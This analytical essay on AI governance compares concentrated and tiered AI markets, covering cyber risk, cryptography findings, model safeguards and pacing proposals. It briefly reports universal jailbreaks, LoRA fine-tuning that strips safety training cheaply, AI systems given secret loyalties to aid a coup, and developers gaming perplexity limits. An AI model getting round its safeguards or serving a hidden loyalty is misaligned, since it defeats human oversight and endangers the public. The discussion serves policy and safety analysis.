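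Recent warnings suggest that the buffer for cyberattacks is short. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a June 2026 statement that "the timeline is not years, it is months". In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter of a "limited window" to protect hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026), which they also called the "defenders' window" (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). Many of the signatories sell security products or the models behind them, but their warning fits the lag of about five months that AISI found in cyber tests.

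### The cryptography findings

In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing could hardly be better because the world was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. AI could therefore test the new algorithms while they were still under consideration. Green made an exception for a future in which AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptography relies on.

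On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced more serious findings. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the federal post-quantum standards. Both companies are bringing forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

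This is a real example of an adaptation buffer, and of how tight one can be. The end of June is almost seven months after the announcement, while open-weight models follow public frontier models by four to six months. The companies probably have more time than this suggests, because they started before the announcement and the models that found the weaknesses aren't public. They also plan to move critical systems first. But most organisations have far fewer engineers. And if the weaknesses affect encryption, moving later can't protect messages that someone has already recorded.

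Secrecy makes it harder for those organisations to judge the urgency. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on December 2 three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat". A hospital's IT department has to use both assessments to set its budget.

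The episode supports the argument that concentration helps defenders, since two companies could agree with one government to keep the details secret. Among forty developers of similar skill, one might well have published them. But two teams found weaknesses separately within months, so a third could too. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that there are also laboratories outside America, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

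The new standards may not stay secure either. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Anthropic disclosed on November 30 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind the standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power and is unrelated to the weaknesses described in the joint statement, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group.

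### Safeguards on closed and open-weight models

The developer of a closed model can filter requests, close accounts, withdraw the model and offer different capabilities to different customers. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

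These safeguards are imperfect but have improved. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across many harmful requests, for every system it tested. But AISI's experts needed ten minutes to find one for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A closed developer that discovers a jailbreak can also block it for all users.

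Publishing a model's parameters gives up most of these controls. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that when people run models on their own hardware, nobody can detect misuse or enforce safeguards. Users can also train the safeguards away. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this to Meta's model with one graphics card and under $200. The altered model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general abilities. Once one person has done this, others can copy the result.

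A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text relevant to biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering caused no visible loss of other abilities, and the models resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance from a search engine. The method is also less promising for cyberattacks, because finding a flaw takes much the same skills whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it.

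Safeguards are therefore strongest on closed models, whether frontier or cheap, and weakest on open-weight ones. A concentrated market would still contain open-weight models, and an attacker needs only one.

### The case for publishing models anyway

Open-weight models have security benefits too. Lermen and colleagues could measure how fragile Meta's safeguards were because Meta had published the weights. Outsiders can repeat an experiment on an open-weight model years later, whereas the developer of a closed model may have withdrawn it by then.

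Open weights also reach defenders whom a restricted release leaves out. Anthropic chose the organisations that could use Mythos Preview, but a water utility in a poor country can run an open-weight model without anyone's approval. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a* (2025) argues that export controls can't keep up with a technology so easy to copy, and recommends AI that learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* expects AI security to resemble fraud prevention, in which companies assume criminals have good tools and harden and monitor their systems accordingly.

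A customer with its own copy of a model also depends less on a supplier or a foreign government. The US order of June 2026 cut users off from Fable 5 for almost three weeks, but such an order could not have deleted an open-weight model from their machines.

These are good reasons to publish most models, but they don't require developers to publish a newly dangerous capability immediately. Researchers and small utilities lose something by waiting six months, but they still get the model, whereas a developer that publishes too early can't take it back. A delay for specific capabilities, which Toner also favours, keeps most of the benefits of publishing.

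### A few owners of the strongest systems

Restricting access has its own danger, because whoever controls the restricted systems gains power over everyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the observation that anyone who wants to seize a country needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that can do those people's jobs would remove that check. They describe three ways in which a small group could take advantage:

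- A head of state or company replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal to that person alone.
- Someone who helps to build a system gives it a secret loyalty, which survives when governments and armies adopt it.
- A few people get exclusive access to capabilities useful for a coup, such as advanced hacking, weapons design and strategic planning.

A concentrated market makes secret loyalties more dangerous. Like ordinary flaws, they are more likely to turn up somewhere among forty systems than among four. But one compromised system out of forty would do 2.5% of the work, while one out of four would do 25%, possibly including much of the work of the army and the police. Thorough audits could reduce this danger, and four systems are easier to audit than forty.

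Exclusive access depends more on what developers withhold than on market shares. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. If the companies act on that view, all customers might use mid-level models while a few hundred people have something far stronger. The public market would look tiered even though capability was more concentrated than ever. The cryptography findings are a small example. The Rupture Brief describes knowledge of the flaws as becoming "the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult.

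Precautions against misuse can therefore make a seizure of power easier. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share strong capabilities with several independent groups, so that no leader has them alone, and let outsiders check systems for hidden loyalties. Trusted-access programmes can help guard against both misuse and a seizure of power if they include courts, legislatures, rival companies and allied governments as well as the agencies a government favours.

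A developer with a long lead could gain economic control without a coup by keeping its best model for its own businesses and competing against customers who have only the second-best. That seems unlikely while rivals release models within weeks of one another, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' data. The danger would be greater if automated research made one developer's lead last.

The tiered market spreads power but is harder to govern. If each developer has a 95% chance of keeping a safety agreement, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all keep it is 81% with four developers and 13% with forty. In practice developers watch one another, so one defection makes others more likely. The difficulty depends on how many developers can build a dangerous system, so if the same four companies sold every tier, a government would still have only four to supervise.

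### Compute thresholds and outside testing

Lawmakers often use training compute to decide which developers a rule covers. An AI safety bill that Anthropic drafted, which leaked in October, would count models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his claim that leading models use about 100 times that much compute.

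By Anthropic's figures, some of this year's frontier models used fewer than 10^26 operations, so the gap is smaller for them and a limit of 10^26 would miss them. A limit of 10^25 would cover more models, but if efficiency keeps improving at the current rate, it too would miss some frontier models in about 15 months.

Sacks is right that a fixed compute threshold will cover more and more companies, but it will also miss more and more dangerous models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum user worries that the figures undermine international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user replies that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26 operations. Compute thresholds work best in a concentrated market whose leaders are ahead because of their computing power, and they work badly where methods spread quickly.

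Outside testing measures capability directly, but testers have limited time. OpenRouter adds more than 650 models a year. If a thorough test took one team two weeks, testing them all would require about 25 teams. One team could test every model from four developers that each released six a year. A regulator in a tiered market would therefore have to screen most models quickly and study only the strongest. Even a thorough test of an open-weight model covers only the version its developer published, and users can alter that version at any time.

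### Waiting periods and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for developers to slow capability gains so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turns this call into principles for a federal law, including risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside each laboratory with roughly the same access as employees. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

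Under his most novel proposal, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their successors faster than people can check them. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own.

The delay would be modest, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Both calculations use models from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so their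 rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Even a four-month delay is nearly as long as the whole open-weight lag, so if one developer waited alone, its competitors could catch up by the time the rule had its full effect. Competitors that depend on distilling the leader's models would gain less. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and concludes that achieving this probably requires an international agreement. A waiting period therefore works only if all of the few developers near the frontier, including those abroad, observe it.

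Other proposals for pacing have the same limitation:

- Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have auditors verify how companies use their chips and cap the share that goes to improving capabilities. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would buy about a year.
- OpenAI has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game it. A model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text worse but could still be extremely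 capable.

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses build. He has a point about makers of specialised models. In the formula for a market with a set entry cost F, the number of firms is proportional to 1/√F. If compliance costs $20 million a year and competing at the frontier costs $1 billion, the rule reduces the number of frontier developers by about 1%. If a maker of specialised models needs only $20 million to compete, the same rule doubles its costs and reduces the number of such firms by about 29%.

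The charge is therefore strong against a rule that covers small developers but weak against one that covers only frontier developers. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when people can download them and remove their safeguards. A law could require cheap screening for dangerous capabilities from all developers, and expensive evaluations only from those whose models show such capabilities.

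Anthropic's critics also include people who want stricter rules. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the October draft is much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and favours Anthropic's business interests. Both criticisms could be right, since a rule can be too expensive for small companies and too lenient for large ones. But some of Amodei's later principles, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), count against the charge of capture. They would let states pass stronger laws in most areas, and complying with the federal law would not protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection from competition or blame would be unlikely to ask for either term.

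*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system. Liability suits a market with many products because regulators don't have to inspect each one in advance. It works poorly for catastrophes. A developer worth $100 million that causes $10 billion of damage can pay for only 1% of it, so it has too little reason to be careful. Larger companies can pay more, which makes liability somewhat more effective in a concentrated market. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

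Waiting periods, caps on research computing, common capability limits and embedded evaluators work only if a few developers hold the strongest capabilities and governments can reach all of them. Outside testing and liability work better under those conditions but are still useful in a tiered market. DNA screening, better software security and emergency planning don't depend on who builds the models, so governments can start on them before they know whether capability will concentrate or settle into tiers.

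| | Concentrated: four frontier systems | Tiered: forty mid-level systems |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Developers can block most users' harmful requests, but this helps only while open-weight models are well behind | Many models pass a threshold at about the same time, and nobody can recall the published ones |
| Defence | A wide lead gives more warning, but small organisations may not get the best models | More defenders have access and spare suppliers, but little advantage over attackers |
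| Power | A few owners could gain exclusive capabilities or hide loyalties in widely used systems | Power is more dispersed, unless developers keep much stronger models for themselves |
| Enforceability | Evaluators and waiting periods are practical if the main countries cooperate | Rules for developers have gaps, so more depends on society's defences |
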